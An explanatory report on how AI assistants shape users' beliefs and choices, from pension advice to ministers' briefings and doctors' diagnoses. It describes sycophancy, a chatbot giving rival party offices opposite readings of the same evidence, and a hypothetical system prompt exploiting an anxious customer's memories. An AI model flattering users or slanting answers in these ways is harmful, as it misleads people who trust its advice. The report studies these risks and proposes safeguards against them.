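# How AI assistants influence the people who use them, and who controls that influence

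## How an assistant can influence its users, and who can change what it says

An AI assistant is a chatbot that answers questions and drafts text in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users. Its rivals include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and some companies make specialised assistants for doctors, lawyers and other professionals. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a statistical system that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. The company that trains the model is the developer. A hospital, bank or ministry that offers an assistant to its staff or customers is a deployer, and it often builds on another company's model.

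People ask assistants about illness, money, politics and arguments at home, and the answers can change what they believe, feel and decide. Developers, deployers and anyone else who can alter the answers therefore have some influence over users.

### Who asks, and what they ask

More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week by December 2026, and over 100 million were paying for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026) reports that Google counts a billion monthly users of its Gemini app, and that Meta gave a similar figure for its assistant in autumn 2025. According to the same article, monthly and weekly counts are not directly comparable, because monthly counts also include people who use an assistant only once a month.

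Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. In it, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. ChatGPT reached 44% of adults, Gemini 24% and Microsoft's Copilot 17%, so a few companies determine most of the answers users get. Adults used chatbots to search for information (42%), get medical advice (20%), follow the news (13%) and get emotional support (10%). Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so machine-written answers also reach some people who never open a chatbot.

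Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for September 2026: 28.1% of messages were requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, and 20.2% were requests for information. Together these make up just under half. Writing accounted for another 21.4%. The data come from accounts that individuals manage themselves, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that they probably understate business and technical use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages by what the user wanted instead of by topic and found nearly the same share: 49% were "asking", meaning that the user wanted information or clarification to inform a decision. That sample ended in mid-2025, but asking was still the largest category outside work a year later, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

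A slant, meaning a consistent lean in what an assistant includes, stresses or leaves out, is much harder for one person to notice in tailored guidance than in information. Two runners who ask for the Boston Marathon qualifying times should get the same numbers, and they can compare them. If they ask for training plans, each gets one fitted to them, so neither has a comparable plan to check theirs against.

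### Where an answer gets its content

Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, explain that developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next word well. The model learns facts this way, and if most of the text about a subject favors one side, the model tends to favor that side too.

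Post-training turns this predictor into something that answers questions. The developer shows the model examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever earns a high grade. The grade may come from a second model trained to judge quality, or from a check against a known correct answer. If agreement earns high grades, the model learns to flatter, a fault known as sycophancy. Developers also use this stage to limit responses they consider harmful. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in what models can do increasingly come from work after the initial training.

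Developers also write rules for the assistant's behaviour, such as what it should refuse and how it should handle contested political questions. Staff can use these rules to instruct the people who rate answers, or to grade answers automatically. Some developers publish their rules.

After training, a deployer can still change what an assistant says through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the model with every query. Deployers normally write their own. For example, a pension provider could add an instruction to mention its own funds first, and this would take effect immediately, without retraining.

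Many assistants have a memory, which stores facts from a user's past conversations for use in later ones. Memory improves the assistant's advice, but it also records worries and weaknesses that someone could use to exploit the user.

An assistant may also search the web or a document store before it answers, and what it finds shapes the reply. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026) notes that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, yet its search function often runs background queries in English whatever language the question came in. A question in Arabic may therefore get an answer drawn from English pages. This can skew what Arabic speakers read, though probably nobody chose it as a way to influence them. Advertisers can also pay for a place in or beside the answer.

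The last source of influence is the interface, including the order of options, the warnings, any pre-ticked boxes and the conversational style. The philosopher Klenk (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that people tend to respond to chatbot text as though an agent with intentions had produced it, even if they don't believe one exists, and that conversational design strengthens this habit. Some assistants are also starting to initiate conversations. According to Mediasat, OpenAI's "dots", personal agents launched in September 2026, run continuously, look through connected email and calendars, and flag changes without waiting for a question. The developer of such a product influences what comes to the user's attention.

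| Point of control | Who can change it | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer; publishers, by what they release or withhold; governments, through privacy and copyright law | The developer's staff; outsiders get a summary at most |
| Post-training on ratings | The developer; raters and users, through the grades they give | The developer's staff; users meet only the altered answers |
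| Written behaviour rules | The developer; governments, through law or as large customers | Anyone, if the developer publishes them; otherwise staff |
| System prompt | The developer in its own app; the deployer in its product | Whoever wrote it; seldom the user |
| Memory of the user | The user, by telling or deleting things; the developer or deployer, which decides what to store and how to use it | The user in part, where the product shows stored facts |
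| Sources and advertisements | The developer or deployer, which picks the search tools; website owners; advertisers | The user sees links and labelled advertisements, but not the pages that the search passed over |
| Interface | The developer or deployer; governments, through required notices | The user sees the screen, but not the versions shown to other people |

The system prompt offers the most influence for the least effort of any point in the table. It is a few lines of text that one employee can edit in an afternoon, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive and involves many people. An edit to the system prompt reaches every user of the product, and nearly all of them can't see it.

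Control is also split among several parties. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in Valencia where thirty experts examined AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks as well as talk. The base model, the search tools, the plug-ins and the user's memory file may each have a different owner. When something goes wrong, it is hard to establish who controlled the decision that mattered, and a supervisor may find that another company holds the logs. Fuller logs would help, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that the logs needed to audit a medical assistant also contain intimate facts about patients.

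### Persuasion, nudges, manipulation and coercion

Someone who can change an assistant's answers may do so to help users or to exploit them, and the terms for distinguishing the two existed before chatbots.

The term "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their book *Nudge* (2008) starts with a school cafeteria, where children take more of whatever sits at eye level. Whoever arranges the food is a "choice architect", and can't avoid the role because the food has to go somewhere. A nudge is any feature of an arrangement that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or much altering what it costs. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Defaults are the strongest everyday example, because many people keep whatever option is already selected for them, even when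 the stakes are high. An assistant can't avoid being a choice architect either, because its answer has to mention something first.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion, in the paper's narrow sense, is an open appeal to someone's capacity to decide, using arguments or resistible incentives that the person can weigh. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, though the person still understands the situation and could explain afterwards why they gave in. Manipulation influences a decision without the person's awareness, typically by exploiting a weakness in how they reason or feel. The paper counts a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits such a weakness.

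Influence can be manipulative even when its purpose is good. Suppose your friends know you want to drink less, and they secretly arrange for articles on alcohol and weight gain to appear in your feed. Even if you then drink less, Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, because your friends influenced you through a plan you did not know about. If they waved a martini in front of you instead, that would only be temptation, because you could see what they were doing.

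Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too vague to base a definition on. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet, for example, works partly through disgust, and no government explains this on the label, so it is unclear whether the influence counts as hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that people can rely on ordinary assumptions about why the warning is there. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print it, those assumptions would be false, and smokers would rightly feel manipulated. Whether such assumptions are true is a good test for assistants too, since most people who ask for advice assume that nobody has paid for the answer.

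Other philosophers hold that manipulation can be open, as with a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues answer that a person who sees the guilt trip and gives in has either faced coercion or acted on bad reasons. That answer seems too simple for chatbots, because a lonely user may see clearly that a companion bot is pleading with them to stay and still feel drawn to stay.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This test for outputs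 requires neither secrecy nor intent, whereas Susser and colleagues require that somebody meant the influence to stay hidden. The difference matters when a model learns to flatter users although nobody at the company wanted it to, because the effect on the user may be the same as if somebody had. It seems right to look for intent when assigning blame and for likely effect when checking what a model produces.

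From here on, "persuasion" means only offering reasons or evidence that a person can inspect and reject. "Manipulation" means influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, so that the person cannot properly weigh it. Real conversations mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client about their body in the same session.

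These definitions suggest four questions to put to any case:

- Whose aim does the influence serve? It may be the user's own, or that of a developer, a deployer, an advertiser or a government.
- Does the user know about the influence and the aim behind it?
- Does it work through reasons, or around them?
- Can the user easily refuse it?

You can't judge a case by one answer alone. The friends with their articles manipulated you even though they served your own aim. Honest persuasion can also do harm. For example, someone might use good evidence to persuade you to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to.

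### One pension question, four answers

An invented case shows how the kinds of influence differ. A woman of 40 has £50,000 in a pension, and she asks the assistant on her provider's website which of two funds to choose. The index fund follows the stock market and charges 0.2% a year. The provider's managed fund charges 1%. If both grow by 5% a year before charges, after 25 years she will have roughly £161,000 in the index fund or £133,000 in the managed one. The provider earns more from the managed fund.

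Suppose the assistant recommends the managed fund and explains why. It states both charges, the £28,000 gap and the provider's interest in her choice. It then argues that the managed fund holds fewer shares and so should fall less in a crash, which could matter if she hopes to retire early. This is persuasion, even though the aim is the provider's, because she can check every step and say no.

The reply could instead describe both funds in the same neutral terms, above a form with the index fund already ticked. A note explains that the provider ticks it for customers who have no preference, and one tap undoes it. The tick is a nudge that works through inertia rather than argument, but does so openly. If the provider ticked the managed fund, dropped the note and made customers phone during office hours to switch, the arrangement would be what Thaler and Sunstein call "sludge", friction that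 keeps people from their own goals. UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that sells subscriptions with one click but accepts cancellations only by phone. It also reports that many American workers failed to join early workplace retirement plans, despite generous employer contributions, because enrolling was so complicated.

In an example of manipulation, the assistant's memory holds a remark she once made about her father, who ran out of money in old age, and the system prompt contains an instruction to steer anxious customers towards the managed fund. The reply brings up her father, dwells on market crashes, recommends the managed fund for peace of mind and omits its charges. Every sentence could be true, and the reply might even look kinder to her than the one that argued openly. She could tell the two apart only if she knew about the instruction and the omitted charges.

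An assistant would be coercing her if it told her that the provider will freeze her account until she moves her money. She would fully understand her situation but have no acceptable alternative. If the threat were a bluff, it would count as manipulation by deception. El-Sayed and colleagues described coercion by AI as largely hypothetical in 2024. A chatbot that only produces text has little it can threaten people with, and in this case the power to freeze the account would belong to the company that holds it.

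### How researchers measure influence

The standard way to measure an assistant's influence is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants either to talk to the assistant under study or to join a control group, whose members talk about something unrelated or to no assistant. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than luck would explain, the difference is the effect of the assistant. For a choice between options, researchers report the difference in percentage points. If 40% of the control group and 46% of the other group pick the managed fund, the effect is 6 percentage points. For opinions, they often report the difference in points on a scale from 0 to 100. To compare studies that used different scales, they divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary between people. A shift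 of 10 points is 0.4 SD if the SD is 25 points, but 1 SD if answers vary less and the SD is 10 points.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes an experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on average relative to a control group. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, compares this to a person mildly opposed to beer becoming lukewarm about it. He also stresses that researchers pay participants in such experiments to talk. Outside the laboratory, a persuader has to get people's attention first.

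Real products are harder to study. When a developer changes a model or system prompt for all users at once, there is no control group, and usually only the company has records of what people asked before and after. Susser and colleagues saw a similar difficulty with manipulation in general, since proving that it succeeded requires evidence about the victims' decisions that outsiders can rarely obtain. They proposed asking instead whether a reasonable person would expect the practice to manipulate. Under this test, a hidden instruction can be called manipulative before anyone has measured its effect, but the test doesn't measure how many people the instruction swayed or by how much.

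## Ministers and officials who consult chatbots

When a minister or civil servant asks an assistant about a policy, the answer can affect people who have never used it. Many officials now ask, but surveys provide much better evidence of how often they ask than of how the answers influence their decisions.

### How much officials use assistants

In 2026 the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. They used it mostly for background research (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). Daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%), and 13% of Democrats avoided AI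 at work, compared with 5% of Republicans.

The 27% figure bears directly on influence, but it covers only the influence that people notice and admit. A staff member whose view shifted because a summary left out an option would have no reason to report being influenced. The figure also doesn't measure how far anyone's views moved, or in which direction.

The UK civil service first asked its staff about AI in autumn 2025, as Dunton (2026) reports in *People Survey 2025*. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* reports that 27% said AI saved them an hour or more each week. This matches the American figure only by coincidence, since the British question was about time. HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* shows that the share was much higher in some of the main policy departments, at 57%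 in the science and technology department, 50% in the Treasury and 48% in the Foreign Office.

Some officials who have access to an assistant rarely or never use it. Japan's Digital Agency offers its assistant, Gennai, to about 180,000 civil servants. Of the 6,439 who answered the agency's survey in August and September 2026, 10.4% used Gennai almost daily and 31.2% rarely or never, according to UA.News' *In Japan, AI saved civil servants 110 minutes of work per week*.

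### What ministers ask

Very few prompts from ministers or officials have become public. The best-known are from Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, and the magazine *New Scientist* obtained them through a freedom-of-information request. There were seven questions, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland. Kyle asked ChatGPT which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI. The question about businesses is the most interesting, because a minister's view of why adoption is slow is likely to shape the remedy he chooses.

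The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2025-00262* (2025) records its refusal of a request for ministers' chatbot logs. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have disclosed more about how they use AI than about their prompts. Officials say neither has used a chatbot for ministerial business, but both use AI privately, and Narayan uses ChatGPT for "core research" and background information, according to Tech.eu.

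In Germany the distinction between official and private use looks even less convincing. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with Claude to structure his thoughts. He gives it unsorted ideas and asks it to organise them and add two or three more. He then thinks about the result and tries again, usually for four or five rounds. Yet when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements can be true if the ministry counts only formal business, but by asking for more ideas he still lets the assistant add options to his agenda.

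The public sometimes learns of a prompt by accident. In November 2026 the *Mail on Sunday* photographed a Downing Street aide on a train using ChatGPT to make a speech by Prime Minister Andy Burnham more emotive. HeadTopics reports that the chatbot recommended a passage about the working men's clubs and choirs that Britain lost as its industries declined.

### Two tests of what officials might be told

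Because real prompts are scarce, AlgorithmWatch wrote prompts that officials might plausibly use. Its researchers automatically varied details such as the minister's name or the source of an argument, and checked how the answers changed.

In one test, an imaginary policy analyst preparing for a hearing of the German parliament's digital committee asked a chatbot to draft two emails. Each replied to a politician's office that had asked the analyst for help with testimony on AI regulation. Each reply had to assess whether the evidence better supported the case for or against strong regulation, and state a level of confidence.

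In its email, the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, supported strong regulation and feared that dominant companies would otherwise entrench their power. The office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, worried in its email that sweeping rules would favour companies that can afford legal and compliance departments. Both offices said they wanted to follow the evidence and acknowledge uncertainties, and both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's office that it favoured caution, with medium confidence in each case.

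The emails differed in both party and stated worry, so the test can't isolate the effect of party. The chatbot may have agreed with each office's stated worry, as models trained on people's ratings tend to do. The prompt also told it to be "maximally helpful" to each recipient, which encourages one-sided help. A human aide with the same instruction might well write two different sets of talking points, but should judge the evidence the same way in both. Each office would see only its own reply, so neither would discover the contradiction.

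AlgorithmWatch presents this as an example and doesn't name the model. Similar changes to other prompts made no such difference, and sometimes the chatbot pointed out that the prompt asked it to support a particular view. The test therefore shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often it does.

The other test changed only the source given for an argument. The argument was that climate policy needs every zero-carbon technology, including nuclear power, and that excluding nuclear on ideological grounds is indefensible. A model rated the argument's strength from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to KOF, an economics institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it named the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. In the second case, the model's output described such a stance as "highly implausible" for the organisation.

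Loi (2026), a co-author of the AlgorithmWatch report, gives the full record of this run in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated the argument 0.72 when the prompt named no source. The rating was 0.14 lower when the prompt named the foundation and 0.06 higher when it named the institute. But the model gave all seven ratings in a single conversation, so each may have depended on those before it. An earlier version of the paper wrongly stated that each rating came from a new conversation. Loi corrected this in October 2026 and withdrew his estimates of the effect's size and several claims about its cause.

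In 8 of the 26 runs, the ratings didn't change at all. In one of those eight, Sonnet 4 rated a German version of the nuclear argument 0.75 every time, including when the supposed author was a Green politician.

Loi's larger follow-up study is better evidence. Loi registered the design in advance, requested each rating separately, and collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and one automated evaluator. The most striking result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average rating of 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got nearly the same rating from both sources, 0.74 and 0.72. Only the argument that CODEPINK would be unlikely to make was rated lower under its name, which suggests that the model did not simply distrust the group.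 Two of Anthropic's models also showed effects of this kind in some comparisons, while GPT-4o showed little sign of them. Loi collected no ratings of arguments without a source, so the results can't show whether a model penalised one group or rewarded the other.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, collected 192,000 assessments from four models. In one example from the study, recounted by Loi, a model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when no source was named and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position.

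An official may well want an assistant to take account of sources. Loi argues that when nobody can check a claim directly, the identity of the person making it is evidence. A group that argues against its usual position may even deserve extra trust, because it can lose support by doing so. Sonnet 4 reasoned this way in one run, raising its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public borrowing from 0.65 to 0.75 when the source was Christian Lindner, a former finance minister with a reputation for strictness. In another run, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit when the source was Saskia Esken, because the position didn't fit her party. The model gave no rule for when a surprising source should raise a rating and when it should lower it. An official who sees only a low rating can't tell whether it reflects a weak argument, a source with little credibility,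 or doubt that the source ever made the argument.

### When a whole ministry asks the same model

Officials trust a conclusion more when their colleagues reach it too. AlgorithmWatch warns that this can mislead them if they all ask the same model similar questions, because their agreement may come from the model.

Suppose five officials each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If they work independently, all five will be wrong together in about one case in 400. If they all copy an assistant that is right 70% of the time, all five will be wrong in 30% of cases, and the minister will still see five officials who agree.

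A model that adapts to its users could produce more variety between rival parties. But the staff of one ministry serve the same minister, and some official guidance recommends telling the chatbot whom the briefing is for, so the whole team may be giving the model the same hint about which answer would be welcome. This risk is plausible but unmeasured. AlgorithmWatch did not have access to the prompts of a working ministry, so it could not count how often officials converge.

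Governments also have a narrow choice of suppliers. The UK government built an assistant called Redbox on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials could switch between models, according to DSIT's *Redbox*. It had over 6,000 users in summer 2025. By October the government was closing it, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office was replacing its services with Google's Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice had a deal to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT. All of these companies are American. Switzerland's GovGPT also uses an American model, from Meta, but that model is open. A government that runs its own copy of an open model can decide when to change it.

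Dependence on these companies also gives the US government some power over Britain's supply of AI tools. In The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, cites recent White House decisions to block Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain. The British government's science advisers warned in October 2026 that the country could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. They suggested exploring a publicly governed British model, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026).

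Besides cutting off an assistant, a developer could change its answers to steer the British officials who use it. Nothing described here shows that anyone has tried this, but if a developer altered a model that several ministries use, the ministries might struggle to notice. The UK's defence ministry, for example, doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). A British public model would reduce the dependence on American companies, but it would give the British government more control over what its officials read. Governments can also influence an assistant's answers as customers, as the US government does through its rules for the AI it buys.

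### Are human advisers any better?

Officials have always relied on advisers with their own slants, including lobbyists, think tanks and party colleagues, and AlgorithmWatch accepts that hidden influence on government isn't new. Labels mislead people too. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how 510 American adults judged news comments, some containing logical fallacies. Participants saw identical comments with different labels saying whether a human, an AI or both had written them. The labels biased people's judgments more than they biased those of language models. The labels weren't political, so the result doesn't apply directly to the Swiss nuclear test, but it suggests that replacing the assistant with a human adviser wouldn't remove the problem.

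An assistant is also easier to test than a human adviser. Researchers can put the same argument to a model under seven different names, each time in a new conversation, whereas a human adviser would remember the argument and realize what they were doing.

But a minister usually knows whom a lobbyist works for and can ask a rival for the other side, whereas few ministers could say which way their assistant leans on pensions or nuclear power. Human advisers also have a reason to be consistent that chatbots lack, because a lobbyist who told two parties opposite things about the same evidence would risk losing the trust of both. The comparison with advisers is therefore a good argument against banning assistants from ministries, but a weak one against checking them.

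### Has a chatbot changed a policy?

Nobody has shown that a chatbot changed a government's policy. The best-known suspected case is the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced many of the strange rates, and found that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, though the chatbots also warned that it was extremely simplistic. AlgorithmWatch calls the link "admittedly unprovable". The officials who set the rates could have come up with such a simple formula themselves, so the resemblance alone can't show that they used a chatbot. Their prompts and early drafts might settle the question.

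There is stronger evidence that AI has played some part in British policy. Officials told Dunn (2026), for *The silent coup*, that an act of parliament includes text written by a language model. He also reports that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in its June 2025 Spending Review. Neither example shows that a law or a budget would have been different without AI.

Civil servants report few failures with AI. *Back civil servants to ‘rewire Whitehall’, report urges*, from the civil service union FDA, describes a survey of 2,067 civil servants for a report by the union and the Fabian Society, a think tank. In the survey, 79% were at least slightly concerned about AI in their organisation, but only 3% gave examples of something that had gone wrong. This is mildly reassuring about obvious errors but less so about slant, because staff are unlikely to notice when a summary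 omits an option.

### What would catch a slanted answer

Under most official guidance, staff should check what an assistant produces and keep a "human in the loop". AlgorithmWatch reviewed guidance from the UK, Germany, Switzerland and the EU and found that it often does not specify what the human should look for. An answer can be accurate and still favour one side, so checking facts is not enough. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

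A better safeguard is to ask the same question in several ways, as Germany's federal guidelines and a guide from Cambridge's Bennett School recommend. This would have exposed the problem in the test on AI regulation. If an official changes only the stated worry and the verdict reverses, the verdict depends on the worry rather than the evidence. Each version needs a new chat so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Rewording can't reveal a slant that appears in every version. To find that, officials need sources other than the model, such as experts or an ordinary literature search. Officials could also abuse the method by trying prompts until one gives the answer they want.

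A written record makes this kind of abuse harder if somebody reads it. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh that AlgorithmWatch published in June 2026, sets out a procedure based on such records. Staff first decide whether the chatbot could affect the goals, the options or whose interests count. Copying figures into a table usually wouldn't qualify, but drafting a minister's briefing would. One named person is then responsible for how the team uses the chatbot, and a colleague checks the work. The responsible person varies the prompts, removes or swaps the names of sources, and notes what the chatbot contributed and what the team accepted. The colleague can send the work back. Because nobody can spot convergence by reviewing one person's work, the whole team also compares samples from time to time and treats similar answers as "shared influence" rather than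 consensus.

In an invented example in the guidelines, an official writes down the groups affected and the likely trade-offs, and sends the list to a manager before asking a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion. The chatbot recommends charging drivers, but when the official mentions low-income commuters, it recommends more public transport. Writing and sending the list first is probably the most useful step in the procedure, because the manager can compare the list with the final briefing and ask whether the official or the chatbot was behind each change.

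Helming and Marsh offer reasons for these steps but no experimental results, and the steps are voluntary. They also take time, which many officials hope to save by using an assistant. A civil servant who saves an hour a week could easily spend it on the checks for a single briefing. It would make sense to keep the full procedure for papers that set out a minister's options, and to ask for only the list and a few reworded prompts in smaller tasks.

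## Trials in which doctors were given wrong AI advice

Automation bias is easier to measure in medicine than in government because most medical cases have a known diagnosis. Researchers can show doctors a wrong diagnosis and count how often they adopt it. A minister's question about traffic or nuclear power rarely has one agreed answer, so it is hard to prove that a chatbot misled anyone.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. One is the error of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and patients got drugs they didn't need in 10%.

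A person makes an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

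### Doctors trained to question AI

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial with 44 doctors. The team recruited them in Pakistan and ran the trial between June and August 2025. The doctors should have been hard to mislead, because all of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

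Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from short written descriptions. The researchers offered half of the doctors ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and offered the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six. Reading the recommendations was optional, and all the doctors could also use conventional reference sources. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

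Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for doctors given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for doctors given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true gap) of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other, a gap of 18.3 points after adjustment.

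These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases seen by the group given flawed advice contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But the comparison group had correct AI advice, so some of the gap may come from the help those doctors received, and the trial can't show that flawed advice left doctors worse off than having no chatbot. It also can't show what the course achieved because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. It does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the chatbot were not enough to protect these doctors from its errors.

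### Experience and citations

In an earlier study, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects doctors from wrong AI advice. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

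With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings, so the study can't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in clinics.

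A person may be able to mislead doctors as easily as an AI can. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. But a human expert's mistake usually reaches fewer hospitals than a mistake in a widely used model.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether citations let doctors check an AI assistant's advice. The assistant, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology first answered 16 questions each on their own. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the sources supported them, and could revise their own. CORA made enough errors that the researchers did not need to plant any.

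Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come from harder questions. But if the citations did cause the difference, a link to a respectable journal can make a wrong answer more dangerous, because the doctor feels that the answer has already been checked.

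The format of an explanation also affects doctors' accuracy. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A plausible reason is that doctors can find a faulty step when the reasoning is laid out, which a bare list doesn't let them do.

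### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI, split into two groups, worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

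Only one group also saw the remedy, which had two parts. The first was a note of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that the physicians would know roughly how much to trust it in general. The second was a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the scores of three language models from different families. The physicians could still accept or reject any recommendation.

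The group with the remedy scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The two trials used different doctors and different models, and the second had no group with error-free advice, so comparing 7.6 with the 14.0 points in the earlier trial doesn't show that the remedy undid half the damage. Because the physicians saw the benchmark note and the traffic light together, it is also unclear whether the note helped or the traffic light alone produced the gain. The score covers all six cases, so it is not known how much of the gain came from catching planted errors.

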